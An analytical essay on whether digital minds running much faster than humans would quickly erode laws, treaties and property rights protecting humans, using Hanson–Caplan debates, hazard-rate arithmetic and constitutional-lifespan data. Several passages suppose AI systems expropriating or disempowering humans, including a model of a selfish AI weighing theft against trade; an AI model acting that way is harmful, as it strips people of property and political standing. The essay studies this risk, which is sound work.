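# Fast digital minds and the lifespan of human-protective norms

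## What does it mean for a mind to run faster than a human?

A digital mind runs on computer hardware instead of in a biological brain. People disagree about whether any exist yet. If such minds form a society with its own laws and politics, the speed of the hardware will determine how fast that society changes. A program that needs an hour on one machine needs a minute on a machine sixty times as fast, and the same may hold for a program that thinks. Digital minds might one day think a thousand times faster than people. Their society would then go through centuries of arguments, laws and changes of government in a few months of human life.

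That prospect raises the question of how long human-protective norms would last. These are the laws, treaties, rights and customs that secure the lives, property or political standing of biological humans, such as the right to vote, the title to a house, a state pension and the rule against killing. Each lasts only as long as enough of the people with power uphold it. Humans with power take decades to give way to others who never agreed to a norm, but fast digital minds could do so in days. Few papers focus on the speed difference itself. One that does is *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2019), which calls it time compression.

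An emulation, or "em" in the economist Robin Hanson's shorthand, is a digital mind made by copying the structure of a particular human brain. Making one would require scanning the brain finely enough to record its neurons and their connections, modeling how each type of component behaves, and running the model on a computer. Nobody can do this yet for a human brain. Other digital minds would be AI systems that aren't copied from a brain.

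Caviola and Saad (2025) define the term more narrowly, counting only computer systems capable of subjective experience. They surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one exists by 2030, and a 65% chance that one exists by 2100. The wider definition leaves open whether a system has subjective experience, which suits a question about politics better.

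### Subjective time and calendar time

Calendar time is time as clocks and biological humans count it. Subjective time is time counted in the amount of thinking or experience a mind gets through. The speed-up factor, k, connects them: it is the number of years of thinking that a mind does in one calendar year, so that

subjective time = k × calendar time

and a human has k = 1. The table shows how much subjective time fits into some familiar stretches of the calendar.

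| Calendar time | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| One day | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| One year | 10 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
| A four-year term of office | 40 years | 4,000 years | 4 million years |

At a speedup of k = 10, a human government would face a decade of developments between annual budgets, which is awkward but recognisable. At k = 1,000, a four-year term holds 4,000 subjective years, roughly the time from Hammurabi's Babylon to the present. Conversation also breaks down, because a three-second question lasts fifty minutes for the digital listener. At k = 1,000,000, thirty years of thinking take about sixteen minutes, and it is hard to see how any human could take part in anything.

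A mind's speed, k, can differ from one mind to another and change over time. Two neighbours could run at different speeds, and an emulation could run fast at work and slowly in retirement.

### Why large speed-ups seem possible

The usual argument compares the speed of electronics with that of nerves. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that computer clocks tick billions of times a second, millions of times the rate at which human neurons fire. Even the fastest neurons fire only about 1,000 times a second. Signals also travel faster in machines than in nerves, where the fastest fibres conduct at around 150 metres a second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that digital minds with humanlike capabilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions, "given a sufficient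 supply of hardware".

That last condition matters a great deal, because a computer needs many clock ticks to update its model of a single neuron, and a brain has tens of billions of neurons all active at once. A single ordinary processor would therefore run an emulation far slower than real time. To reach k = 1,000, a machine would have to spread the brain across an enormous number of processors and still pass signals among them quickly enough. The raw ratios are therefore something like a ceiling. The lower figure, in the thousands, is far enough below it to leave a good deal of room for these slowdowns, while the figure in the millions leaves almost no room.

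Speed also costs money. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take close to double the hardware until it runs well beyond human speed, after which each further increase would be more expensive. Whether a given speed would be worth paying for depends on economics as well as physics.

### Speed, copies and turnover

"Faster" can describe a mind, a workforce or a product cycle, and discussions of AI tend to conflate them. Suppose the owner of an emulated lawyer could either run her at k = 1,000 for a year or run a thousand copies of her at human speed for a year. Both choices yield a thousand years of legal thinking, and they would need about the same hardware if cost rises in proportion to speed. But the single fast lawyer can build on her own ideas for a thousand years, whereas each copy gains at most one year of experience. The copies' advantage is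 in work that can be divided into separate pieces. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) makes the same distinction. It lists the number of copies and the duration of an experience as separate ways in which there can be more of that experience, and defines duration as clock time multiplied by speed of computation.

Copying digital minds has political effects of its own because it changes the number of voters or claimants. Shulman and Bostrom note that, given enough hardware, a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of one human lifetime as a human population would in several centuries.

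Turnover, the replacement of one version by the next, is separate from running speed. Replacing a human adult takes nine months of pregnancy and about twenty years of growing up. An operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully formed copy of the newest version. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure for frequent deletion, because a newer mind may earn more on the same hardware. The result could be a population of psychologically mature but recently created minds that could live for a long time but are soon deleted.

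In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy about his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson forecasts a society in which most ems (brain emulations) are copies of the best few hundred humans and typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Most are short-lived "spurs" that last a few hours before they end or retire. Those that carry on can work for about a hundred subjective years, or a little over five weeks of calendar time, before they have to retire and run more slowly. Hanson thinks the whole era might last only a year or two, which would be one or two thousand subjective years at the same speed.

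Of speed, copying and turnover, only turnover produces political generations, because it replaces the minds that made a rule with minds that had no part in making it. Among humans, ageing and death cause this turnover. Digital minds need not age, so speed alone does not have this effect. An em who signs a treaty protecting humans and then runs for a thousand subjective years is still the party who signed it, and may remember doing so. Copying the em, by itself, only enlarges the group that signed.

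Speed matters because it affects how many generations of minds there can be in a year. If minds run k times faster than humans, and a typical mind holds influence for L subjective years before another replaces it, there are k/L generations per calendar year. With k = 1,000 and a human-like L of 30, that makes about 33 generations a year; with Hanson's century-long careers, it makes ten. The formula holds only if replacement depends on how much subjective time has passed. If a company replaces its minds whenever it releases a new version, and it releases two a year, there are two generations a year whatever the value of k.

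A mind that never leaves office can still change its opinions, and a signatory at k = 1,000 has had about 160 years to do so by the end of February. Conversely, replacing a mind with an exact copy may change nothing. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether such a copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. For politics, this probably matters less than whether the replacement has the same values and commitments, which a "newest edition" may well not have.

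### Does a fast mind live through more time?

So far "subjective time" has covered both thinking and experience. Bostrom and Shulman link the two directly, asserting that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so running the same computation in half the time yields the same quantity and quality of experience. The claim rests on their view that a mind depends on the structure of its computation, not the material that carries it out.

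*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a bioethics thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a mind's experience has to keep pace with its functions. If every process in a simulated mind were slowed down while someone talked to it, but its experience did not slow down in step, the mind would experience the conversation before it took place, which is absurd.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen is more doubtful about the significance of the extra time. He asks whether a pain is worse because it feels longer, when its intensity and its length by the clock stay the same. He sets aside judged duration, a person's belief about how much time has passed, because someone who was in pain for six minutes and believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. That leaves felt duration, the experience of time passing at a certain rate, which is hard to define. An em at k =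 1,000, for example, would presumably experience its own pace as normal.

On one account, how long an experience feels depends on how fast a person thinks relative to outside events. This explains why a driver whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour remembered a few seconds as five minutes. Mogensen replies that the relative speed of thought seems irrelevant in itself to how bad a pain is. He adds that there may be no natural unit for an amount of thinking. Comparing amounts of thinking across very different minds starts to resemble asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

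Another account holds that experience comes in discrete frames, like film, and that each frame counts as one unit of felt time. Animals differ in something like frame rate. Humans stop seeing a light flicker at around 60 flashes a second, pied flycatchers (a small bird) at 146, and honeybees and flies at between 200 and 350. But a mind with continuous experience would have no frames to count. And if human experience consists of brief frames with unconscious gaps between them, extra frames can only fill the gaps. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, adding frames of the same length multiplies the time spent in pain by at most 1 + y/x. For that factor to reach a million, people would have to be unconscious for all but about a millionth of their waking lives.

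Many people find the opposite intuition hard to resist when they think about replays. Mogensen describes a woman, Simone, whose complete neural history lets others simulate her life after her death. Some runs take less than an hour and others take decades. The same computations occur each time, so each life seems equally good. In the working paper that preceded the article, Mogensen (2023) replies that this intuition relies on an omission in the standard mathematical model of computation, the Turing machine. The model specifies the order of the steps but not how long each one takes, so it cannot show that time is irrelevant. He admits that the intuition is hard to give up.

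Mogensen's view is closer to the thesis than it looks. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the fast copies of Simone have exactly the same experiences as the slow ones. But he denies that felt duration determines how much those experiences count, and this may affect what digital minds can claim from others.

Norms weaken when minds draft amendments, find loopholes, form coalitions, vote, stop enforcing a rule or forget why it was there. A system could do all of these without an inner life, so a norm's survival does not depend on whether fast minds have one. The political effect depends on how much thinking gets done in a calendar year and how many rounds of proposal and reply take place. A single mind at k = 1,000 that must bargain with humans spends nearly all its time waiting for them, but a thousand such minds can bargain with one another without that wait.

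Mogensen's worry about units still applies, however. For an emulation, k has a clear meaning because the same processes run in the emulation and the human brain, so their durations can be compared. An AI of another design has no human original to time it against. It might draft a contract a thousand times faster than a lawyer but be no faster at judging whether the other side will honour it. Any single k for such a system is an approximation, and counts of drafts, votes or handovers of power would be a safer measure.

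Current AI shows the difficulty. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents in translating the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. The agents' version took 24 days and came to about 43.1 million lines. If fifty agents had shared the work equally, each would have written about 36,000 lines a day, or 25 a minute around the clock, which no person could do. So the project combined fast individual work with many workers in parallel. It does not yield a value of k, because the original mathematicians had to discover the proof, while the agents started with it. However, the agents also had to repair 34 notable problems in the published record.

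The agents were also not a society, since they worked under people's direction towards a goal that people had set. As of late 2026, there is no established case of digital minds with their own property, offices and laws, so any value of k for digital politics is an assumption.

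## Why would faster minds endanger protections for humans?

Wars, revolutions and expropriations (seizures of property) have recurred throughout history. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if they kept happening at "historically typical intervals, but on digital rather than biological timescales", a human would have to survive "an implausibly large number of upheavals" to live out a normal lifespan. They conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

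They give no figures for this, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose a country goes through one such upheaval per century. At the same rate per subjective year, a society running 1,000 times faster than humans (k = 1,000) would go through ten per calendar year and 800 in an eighty-year human life. A person with a 99% chance of getting through each one with life and property intact would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting through them all. Even at 99.9% each, the chance would be only 45%.

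Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that wars and major shifts of power are caused mainly by social processes and technological progress, both of which faster thinking would accelerate. If these events sped up in proportion to thought, biological humans "would see a lot of turmoil during a single year". They use this point to explain why anyone would work to build very stable institutions. Leaders who cared only about staying safe and in power for the rest of their own lives might still have to make society much more stable than it would otherwise be.

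Together the two passages give an argument with six steps:

1. Human-protective norms depend on institutions that wars, revolutions and expropriations can destroy.
2. Such events come about mainly through thinking and its products, such as persuasion, plotting, bargaining and invention.
3. Digital minds that think k times faster than humans will come to do most of that thinking.
4. The events will therefore happen about k times as often by the calendar, unless something makes them rarer per subjective year.
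5. Humans live, and need their protections, in calendar time.
6. So a norm no more durable than those of the past would last about 1/k as long by the human calendar.

None of these steps requires digital minds to dislike humans. They might fight and rob one another for reasons of their own, and humans would lose their protections along with everyone else. The same reasoning applies if the protections end more quietly, such as by repeal. It doesn't show that collapse is inevitable, because step 4 allows for institutions that fail less often.

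### Hanson's hope and Caplan's objection

Robin Hanson had already suggested why digital minds might leave humans alone. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which ems do nearly all the work while humans live on their investments. Hanson's colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, quoted the key passage on the website Econlib in June 2016 to attack it.

Hanson points out that humans would start out owning everything that the em economy grew from, so as a group they could keep a good deal of it. The "reasonable hope" is that they become the retirees of the new world. People today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political order that everyone relies on, and partly because they have personal ties to retired people. Hanson admits that the analogy is imperfect, since workers today expect to retire, whereas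 no em expects to become human. But ems also retire once their minds become too inflexible to compete, and are then vulnerable in much the same way as humans.

The hope requires ems to rely on the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or on closely connected ones, and to keep many direct social ties to humans. The second condition looks hard to meet at k = 1,000, when ordinary conversation between ems and humans is barely possible.

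Caplan objects that ems would live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%. In another assessment a few days later, also on Econlib (2016), he added that the risk would probably rise. Within a few of their own generations, ems would develop "a radically separate identity and social network". They would vastly outnumber humans, who would hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy.

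Caplan doesn't expect any of this to happen. He thinks people would choose docile, robot-like humans to copy, and that such ems would pose no serious threat. He argues that Hanson is being inconsistent, because if ems are as human as he describes in the book, they will also do what humans have done to rich, outnumbered and idle minorities.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could. He said that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, which lasts a year or two. Caplan replied on Econlib that guarantees were beside the point, because his own argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out one year in. He asked whether that argument was wrong and, if so, why.

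Hanson does not dispute the arithmetic in his answer. He even concedes the general point in his chapter summaries, where he writes that instabilities in em civilization limit how long slow humans and slow em retirees can expect to live.

### Working the numbers

If each generation has a 99.5% chance of leaving humans their property, the risk that at least one of n generations doesn't is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. Caplan doesn't say how many generations fit into a year, but his answer of about 39% requires about 100, which would mean 25-year generations at k = 2,500. At Hanson's typical speed of k = 1,000, there would be 40 such generations in a year, and the risk would be about 18%. Hanson's century-long careers imply ten generations a year at that speed, which would make the risk about 5%.

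So Caplan's rejoinder claims more than his own figure supports. A 39% risk in the first year doesn't make expropriation likely by the end of it, and at 100 generations a year the risk passes 50% only after about 17 months. Expropriation also needn't mean extermination. But these corrections add only months or a few years to the time humans could expect to keep their property, and most would presumably want to keep it longer.

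The 0.5% is an illustration, and Caplan gives no evidence for it. It is arguably low, which favors Hanson's argument. At human speed, a protection that faced a 0.5% risk every 25 years would have an even chance of lasting about 3,500 years, far longer than any constitution has lasted.

Since nobody knows how long an em generation would be, it is easier to work with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an institution ends, given that it has lasted so far. Let h be the hazard per subjective year. In T calendar years, a society at speed k lives through kT subjective years. If h is constant, then

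survival over T calendar years = exp(−hkT)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This is Caplan's multiplication again, with the generations cut into ever shorter steps. Speed and time enter only as a product, so fifty calendar years at k = 1,000 are as dangerous as 50,000 years at human speed.

A 0.5% risk per 25-year generation is about a 1 in 5,000 risk per subjective year. The table shows the chance that a protection survives at this level of risk, and how low the risk would have to be for a 99% chance of lasting fifty calendar years.

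| Speed-up factor | Survives 1 year | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years | Hazard needed for 99% over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% | 1 in 5,000 |
| k = 10 | 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 1 in 50,000 |
| k = 100 | 98% | 82% | 37% | 1 in 500,000 |
| k = 1,000 | 82% | 14% | 0.005% | 1 in 5 million |

Most people would readily accept Caplan's assumed risk at human speed, but at k = 1,000 the same risk leaves almost no chance of reaching the fifty-year mark. Restoring 99% safety would require a hazard of 1 in 5 million per subjective year. That corresponds to a half-life of about 3.5 million subjective years, more than ten times as long as Homo sapiens has existed, which gives some idea of how demanding Bostrom and Shulman's "ultra-stable" requirement is.

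### Could self-interest make expropriation that rare?

Several writers have argued that even powerful and selfish AIs would have good reasons to leave human property alone. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize extends Hanson's hope to AIs that are not copies of humans. Alaska couldn't win a war against the other 49 American states, yet they don't amend the constitution to divide up its property, which Assadi puts at about a trillion dollars. He argues that if they did, everyone else would see that they might be next and would have less reason to work or invest. He notes that industrial output fell by 80% when the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917.

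Filan objects that Alaskans do useful work, while humans in this future would do none. AIs could deny property rights to anyone who isn't useful, including humans, and go on respecting one another's property. Assadi replies that the group of useful AIs would not stay the same. Suppose there are three grades of AI, and the weakest still does useful work. As AI improves, that grade will one day be as useless as humans are, and it will have savings to lose, so it has reason to oppose any rule that lets the useful rob the useless.

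This reply holds however fast minds run, since a mind that expects to become obsolete has the same reason to protect the obsolete whether that will happen in thirty years or eleven days. But it applies only to minds that expect to retire with property, which excludes short-lived spurs and minds due for deletion. The motive would have to come from longer-lived minds that own property, so much depends on whether those minds hold the power.

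Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and can either trade with humans or steal from them. If humans can punish theft severely enough, it trades. If they can't, but can flee to a rival AI's territory, the risk of losing them restrains it. If they can't flee either, a patient AI still takes only part of what they produce, because people who lose everything produce less for it to take next year. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity may pay in advance for goods that don't exist yet, since it can't steal them. The worst outcome in the model occurs only when the AI is short-sighted and humans can neither credibly punish it nor escape.

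This result requires the AI to be patient, and a faster AI may be less patient because human farms and factories still produce their output in calendar time. Suppose an AI experiences 1,000 subjective years per calendar year (k = 1,000) and values a payment 1% less for each subjective year it has to wait. Goods due in one calendar year are then worth about 1/23,000 of their full value to it, so it has little reason to wait for them instead of taking everything now. An AI that discounted by calendar time would not have this problem. The result is also in tension with Caplan's picture, because if humans live off their investments and produce nothing, an AI has no output to preserve.

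These incentives could plausibly lower the hazard, perhaps by a lot, but none of the arguments includes an estimate of how much. At k = 1,000, the hazard has to fall a thousandfold from a level that was already low by historical standards.

### What if the risk isn't constant?

The formula assumes that the hazard follows subjective time, so that the events leading to an expropriation take a thousandth as long when the participants think a thousand times faster. Any step that depends on a factory or a human vote won't speed up that much. The formula also assumes that h is constant, but how the risk changes over time can matter as much as its size.

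Caplan's calculation assumes that each generation poses a 0.5% risk even if all the earlier ones left humans alone. That is doubtful for ems because most of them would be copies of the same few hundred people, so if one generation leaves humans alone, later ones may well do the same. In the extreme case where every generation would make the same choice, the total risk is 0.5% however many generations there are.

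In a less extreme version, the hazard is uncertain. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last longer. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this happens even when the hazard is constant rather than falling with age, as long as its size is uncertain. Fragile things tend to fail early, so survival is evidence of a low hazard.

Suppose the unknown hazard averages 1 in 5,000 per subjective year and follows an exponential distribution, in which low values are more likely than high ones. The chance of survival is then 1/(1 + mkT), where m is the average hazard. After fifty calendar years at k = 1,000, that gives 9%, against 0.005% when the hazard is known to be 1 in 5,000. Uncertainty raises the chance because the hazard may turn out to be tiny. But a 99% chance of survival still requires an average hazard of about 1 in 5 million per subjective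 year.

Age might also strengthen a norm directly, as people come to take it for granted and build their plans around it. Suppose the accumulated risk, which is hkT in the formula, grows only with the square root of subjective time, so that a norm four times as old faces half the hazard. Running society at k = 1,000 then multiplies a new norm's accumulated risk over fifty calendar years by about 32 instead of 1,000. If the norm had a 99% chance of lasting fifty years at human speed, it now has a 73% chance, which is still far from safe but much higher than the 0.005% under a constant hazard. Caplan instead expected the hazard to rise as ems grew apart from humans. If he is right, the constant-hazard formula is too optimistic.

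Speed matters least if most of the danger lies in a few early choices. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, applies the same kind of model to human extinction. A constant risk makes the chance of survival decay exponentially, while a risk confined to a single transition changes the shape of the curve. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the founders of a digital society leave humans out of its laws, and no danger afterwards. Humans then have a 70% chance of keeping their protections, whether over one year or fifty, and whether k is 10 or 1,000. Speed would still shorten the founding itself, since a constitutional convention that took four subjective months at k = 1,000 would be over in about three hours.

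Early danger could also give way to safety gradually. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. Suppose that in each subjective year a protection has a chance h of ending and a chance s of becoming permanent. The chance that it ends before it becomes permanent is h/(h + s), which does not depend on the speedup k. If h is 1 in 5,000 and s is 1 in 500, that chance is about 9%. The protection would take about 450 years on average to either end or become permanent at human speed, and between five and six months at k = 1,000.

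## How long have constitutions, treaties and legal norms lasted?

Caplan's 0.5% risk per generation was an illustration, but there are good records of how long real institutions have lasted. The best ones cover national constitutions, which set out who holds power and what the state may not do to people. About half of constitutions end within 19 years. If the risk is the same every year, roughly 1 in 27 ends each year, which is about 180 times the annual risk of 1 in 5,000 for the property rights in Caplan's example.

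In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) traced the constitutional history of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. They counted a document as a constitution if it was labelled in its text as a constitution, fundamental law or basic law, if its provisions made it the highest law, or if it established or suspended an executive or legislature. Of the 792 constitutional systems they identified, 192 were still in force, 518 had been replaced, and 82 had been formally suspended.

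By their definition, a constitution ends when a government suspends it or replaces it without following its rules for amendment. A constitution amended under those rules survives, however much of it changes. South Korea has thoroughly rewritten its constitution by amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. But the definition usually separates big changes from small ones. Across 92 features of the text, the correlation between new constitutions and the ones they replaced was 0.53, compared with 0.98 between amended constitutions and their earlier versions.

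### Which figure for the typical lifespan?

Published estimates of how long a typical national constitution lasts range from 8 years to 19. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton gave a median of 8 years and a mean of 14.9 in a 2006 draft paper. The 2007 version has a mean of 17 and estimates that half of constitutions end by age 18. According to the description of their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, only half last more than nineteen years. The publisher's page has a nearly identical description, but with "nine" instead of "nineteen".

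| Figure | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | Median, with no stated allowance for constitutions still in force | 736 constitutions, 2006 draft |
| 14.9 years | Mean, on the same basis | 736 constitutions, 2006 draft |
| 17 years | Mean, probably on a similar basis | 792 systems, 2007 paper |
| 18 years | Median, allowing for constitutions still in force | 792 systems, 2007 paper |
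| 19 years | Median predicted by a statistical model | 2009 book |
| 9 years | Probably a misprint for 19 | Publisher's description of the book |

Much of the disagreement comes from constitutions that haven't ended yet. Germany's, adopted in 1949, was 57 years old in 2006 and still in force. Treating 57 years as its full lifespan makes constitutions look more fragile than they are, and leaving it out makes the error worse. Survival analysis avoids the problem by calculating, for each age, what share of the constitutions that reached it ended at that age. The 18-year median comes from a survival curve built this way. The same curve implies a mean of at least 23 years, because a minority of constitutions last very long. The published mean of 17 is therefore probably a raw average.

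Nineteen years is the best single figure for the half-life of constitutions, the time by which half of them have ended. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) calls it the average predicted age at death, which sounds like a mean, but a median of 19 fits both the book's description and the 2007 curve.

The 19-year figure is also a worldwide one, and lifespans differ widely by region. In *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (2025), the legal scholar Jones points out that 19 years is a prediction. The observed means Jones calculates are 43 years in Western Europe and North America, 52 in Oceania and 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

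How the hazard changes with age is less clear. In the 2006 draft, it peaks when a constitution is in its early forties and again at about 140, though very few last that long. In the 2007 paper, it peaks at about 10 and 35 and stays fairly high until almost 50. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a blog post that quotes the book, gives a single peak of 27 endings per 1,000 constitutions at age 15, falling to 20 per 1,000 by age 50. Those rates are hard to reconcile with a 19-year median, since even a constant 27 per 1,000 would give a half-life of about 26 years.

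Assuming that constitutions face the same risk of ending every year works tolerably well for their first fifty years. With a half-life of 18 years, 15% would still be in force at age 50, compared with 19% on the 2007 curve. The assumption fails badly for the oldest constitutions. Ginsburg and Melton count 37 constitutions written between 1789 and 1814, of which two, the American and the Norwegian, were still in force in 2014. At a constant half-life of 19 years, each of the 37 would have had about a 1 in 1,500 chance of lasting two centuries. Either some constitutions faced a much lower risk than others from the start, or the risk fell as they aged.

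By 2014, only 14 of more than 900 constitutions had lasted 100 years, although most of the others were too recent to have done so. Even a constitution that has lasted more than a century can be replaced, and Sweden replaced its 1809 constitution after 165 years.

### What ends constitutions, and what helps them last

Elkins and colleagues see ambitious leaders as the main threat to constitutions. A leader who dislikes a constitutional limit can obey it, change it legally or get rid of the constitution. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have stopped President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and brought in another. The prospect of many people resisting together might deter such a leader. A written constitution helps by giving them a shared definition of a violation, but it has no effect unless they act.

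In the 2007 analysis, which adjusts for other factors, a coup roughly doubled the risk that a constitution would end, and defeat in war raised it by about half. Each new constitution in an adjacent country over the previous five years raised the risk by 12%. More than half of constitutions still survived major crises.

An ordinary change of leader was associated with a slightly lower risk, although the statistical evidence is weak. Digital minds might change leaders every few calendar days. If the result holds, such rapid turnover need not be dangerous in itself, provided each new leader takes office under the existing rules.

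The researchers identify three features of constitutions that last: inclusion, detail and ease of amendment. Inclusion means the public helped write or approve the document. In the 2007 data, public ratification helped constitutions last in democracies but not in autocracies, where a referendum may be only for show.

The researchers had expected long constitutions to be less adaptable, so the value of detail surprised them. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that agreeing on details is a sign of trust between the parties. Details also make the rules clearer in a crisis, and details that promise something to a powerful group give that group a reason to defend the whole document.

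Ease of amendment had one of the largest effects on how long a constitution lasted. A constitution that was easy to amend had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, against 13% for one that was hard to amend. Constitutions that courts had the power to interpret also had a much lower risk of ending, perhaps because reinterpretation can take the place of a formal change.

These are correlations, and a country that can agree on a detailed, flexible constitution may already be unusually stable. An easily amended constitution can also last for centuries because each majority rewrites the parts it dislikes, including the minority's protections. Norway's constitution had gone through 316 amendments by 2014. Many of them extended rights, such as the 1851 amendment that ended the ban on Jews entering the country, but the same procedure can be used to remove rights.

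### Treaties between states

Treaty half-lives are not comparable to the 19-year figure, because states design many treaties to end. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of treaties from the United Nations' collection and found that governments often choose a fixed term, especially when unsure how an agreement will turn out. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in 1970 for 25 years. Its members could have let it lapse in 1995 without breaking any promise, but they extended it indefinitely.

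A better test is what states do when a promise becomes hard to keep. In 2000, Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell compared the exact terms of alliances from 1816 to 1944 with what the allies did once war broke out. The allies kept their word about three-quarters of the time. Earlier researchers' estimates were much lower because they had counted allies as unreliable for staying out of wars their treaties didn't oblige them to join.

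Leeds and Burcu Savun later found that states were more likely to break an alliance before its term was up if one partner had become stronger or weaker since signing, had changed its political institutions or had found new allies. In a 2009 study with Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel, Leeds found that a new leader who relied on different supporters made a breach more likely in non-democracies but not in democracies. As with constitutions, the change of leadership itself seems to have mattered less than what replaced the old leadership and how.

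States can also leave a treaty lawfully. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 among more than 5,000 multilateral treaties. Because one treaty can have dozens of members, this suggests that most states stay in most of the treaties they join. Some commitments can last for centuries. The alliance between England and Portugal dates from the fourteenth century, and Britain invoked it in 1943 to obtain bases in the Azores.

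Most treaties, however, are between states that can retaliate or at least find other partners. Humans facing a much larger and faster digital population might have neither option.

### Promises to a weaker people

Treaties between settler governments and Indigenous nations are a closer parallel, because one side was growing quickly and the other was losing the power to enforce the agreement. When the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, Māori far outnumbered settlers in New Zealand. The treaty guaranteed Māori undisturbed possession of their lands. By 1858 settlers slightly outnumbered Māori, and in 1863 the colonial government invaded the Waikato region and passed a law that let it confiscate Māori land.

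The United States made similar promises, with similar results.

| Promise | Breach | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Holston, 1791: the Cherokee keep all land they have not ceded | The army forces most of the Cherokee west, 1838 | 47 |
| Treaty of Canandaigua, 1794: the Seneca keep their land undisturbed | The Kinzua Dam floods part of it, 1965 | 171 |
| Treaty of Waitangi, 1840: Māori keep their lands | Invasion and confiscation, 1863 | 23 |
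| Treaty of Medicine Lodge, 1867: the Kiowa and Comanche give up no more land unless three-quarters of their adult men agree | Congress opens the land to settlers without that consent, 1900 | 33 |
| Treaty of Fort Laramie, 1868: the Sioux keep the Black Hills under the same consent rule | Congress takes the hills after the discovery of gold, 1877 | 9 |

These are famous cases, not a representative sample, so the gaps can't be averaged into a half-life, and the cases are more useful as evidence of what went wrong. In each one, the land or its resources became more valuable to the stronger side, and the weaker side could no longer punish a breach. The consent rules in the Medicine Lodge and Fort Laramie treaties were specific and easy to check, but they failed because the government they were supposed to restrain also decided whether to obey them. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the US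 Supreme Court held that Congress could override such treaties.

States later made some amends for broken promises. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Comparative Constitutional Law*, summarize legal scholar Claire Charters's comparison of three countries. In all three, the state at first respected Indigenous sovereignty and control of land, then retreated, and later recognized more rights before a political backlash. New Zealand created a tribunal to hear claims under the Treaty of Waitangi in 1975. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld compensation to the Sioux for the Black Hills, but they have refused the money because they want the land back.

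The parallel has limits. Settlers wanted the land that Indigenous nations lived on, while digital minds might have less use for farms and houses, though they would need energy and space for hardware. But a digital population could become dominant much faster than settler populations, which took decades.

### When a document outlives its protections

A human-protective norm is usually one part of a constitution or treaty, and it can last longer than the rest of the document or end sooner. France's Civil Code, which contains the country's basic rules on property, dates from 1804 and has outlasted every French constitution written before 1958. A French landowner in the nineteenth century could keep the same title to the same farm through several changes of regime.

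The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race. From 1890, Southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and other devices to stop nearly all Black citizens from voting, and this continued on a large scale until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The amendment's text stayed the same throughout, and the US constitution counts as an unbroken success in the lifespan data even though this protection failed for decades.

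A constitution can also keep its name while the system of government changes. The Dutch constitution dates from 1815, but Ginsburg and Melton (2015) note in *The Netherlands Constitution* that an 1848 revision altered 114 provisions and introduced direct elections to the lower house. Some scholars regard the result as a different constitution.

So the 19-year figure measures how long governments keep a constitutional framework. For any particular protection, it could be too low or too high.

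### From nineteen years to seven days

If everything that ends a constitution happened 1,000 times as fast (k = 1,000), the half-life of 19 years would shrink to about seven days. It would be about ten weeks at k = 100 and not quite two years at k = 10. At k = 1,000, the whole history of the US constitution so far would take twelve weeks, and the more than six centuries of the Anglo-Portuguese alliance would take less than eight months.

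The seven-day figure would work as a forecast only if the causes sped up along with thought, including those that depend on factories or human votes.

Digital societies would also have to be about as fragile per subjective year as human states have been since 1789. There is no direct evidence on this, and even among humans the rate varies threefold between regions.

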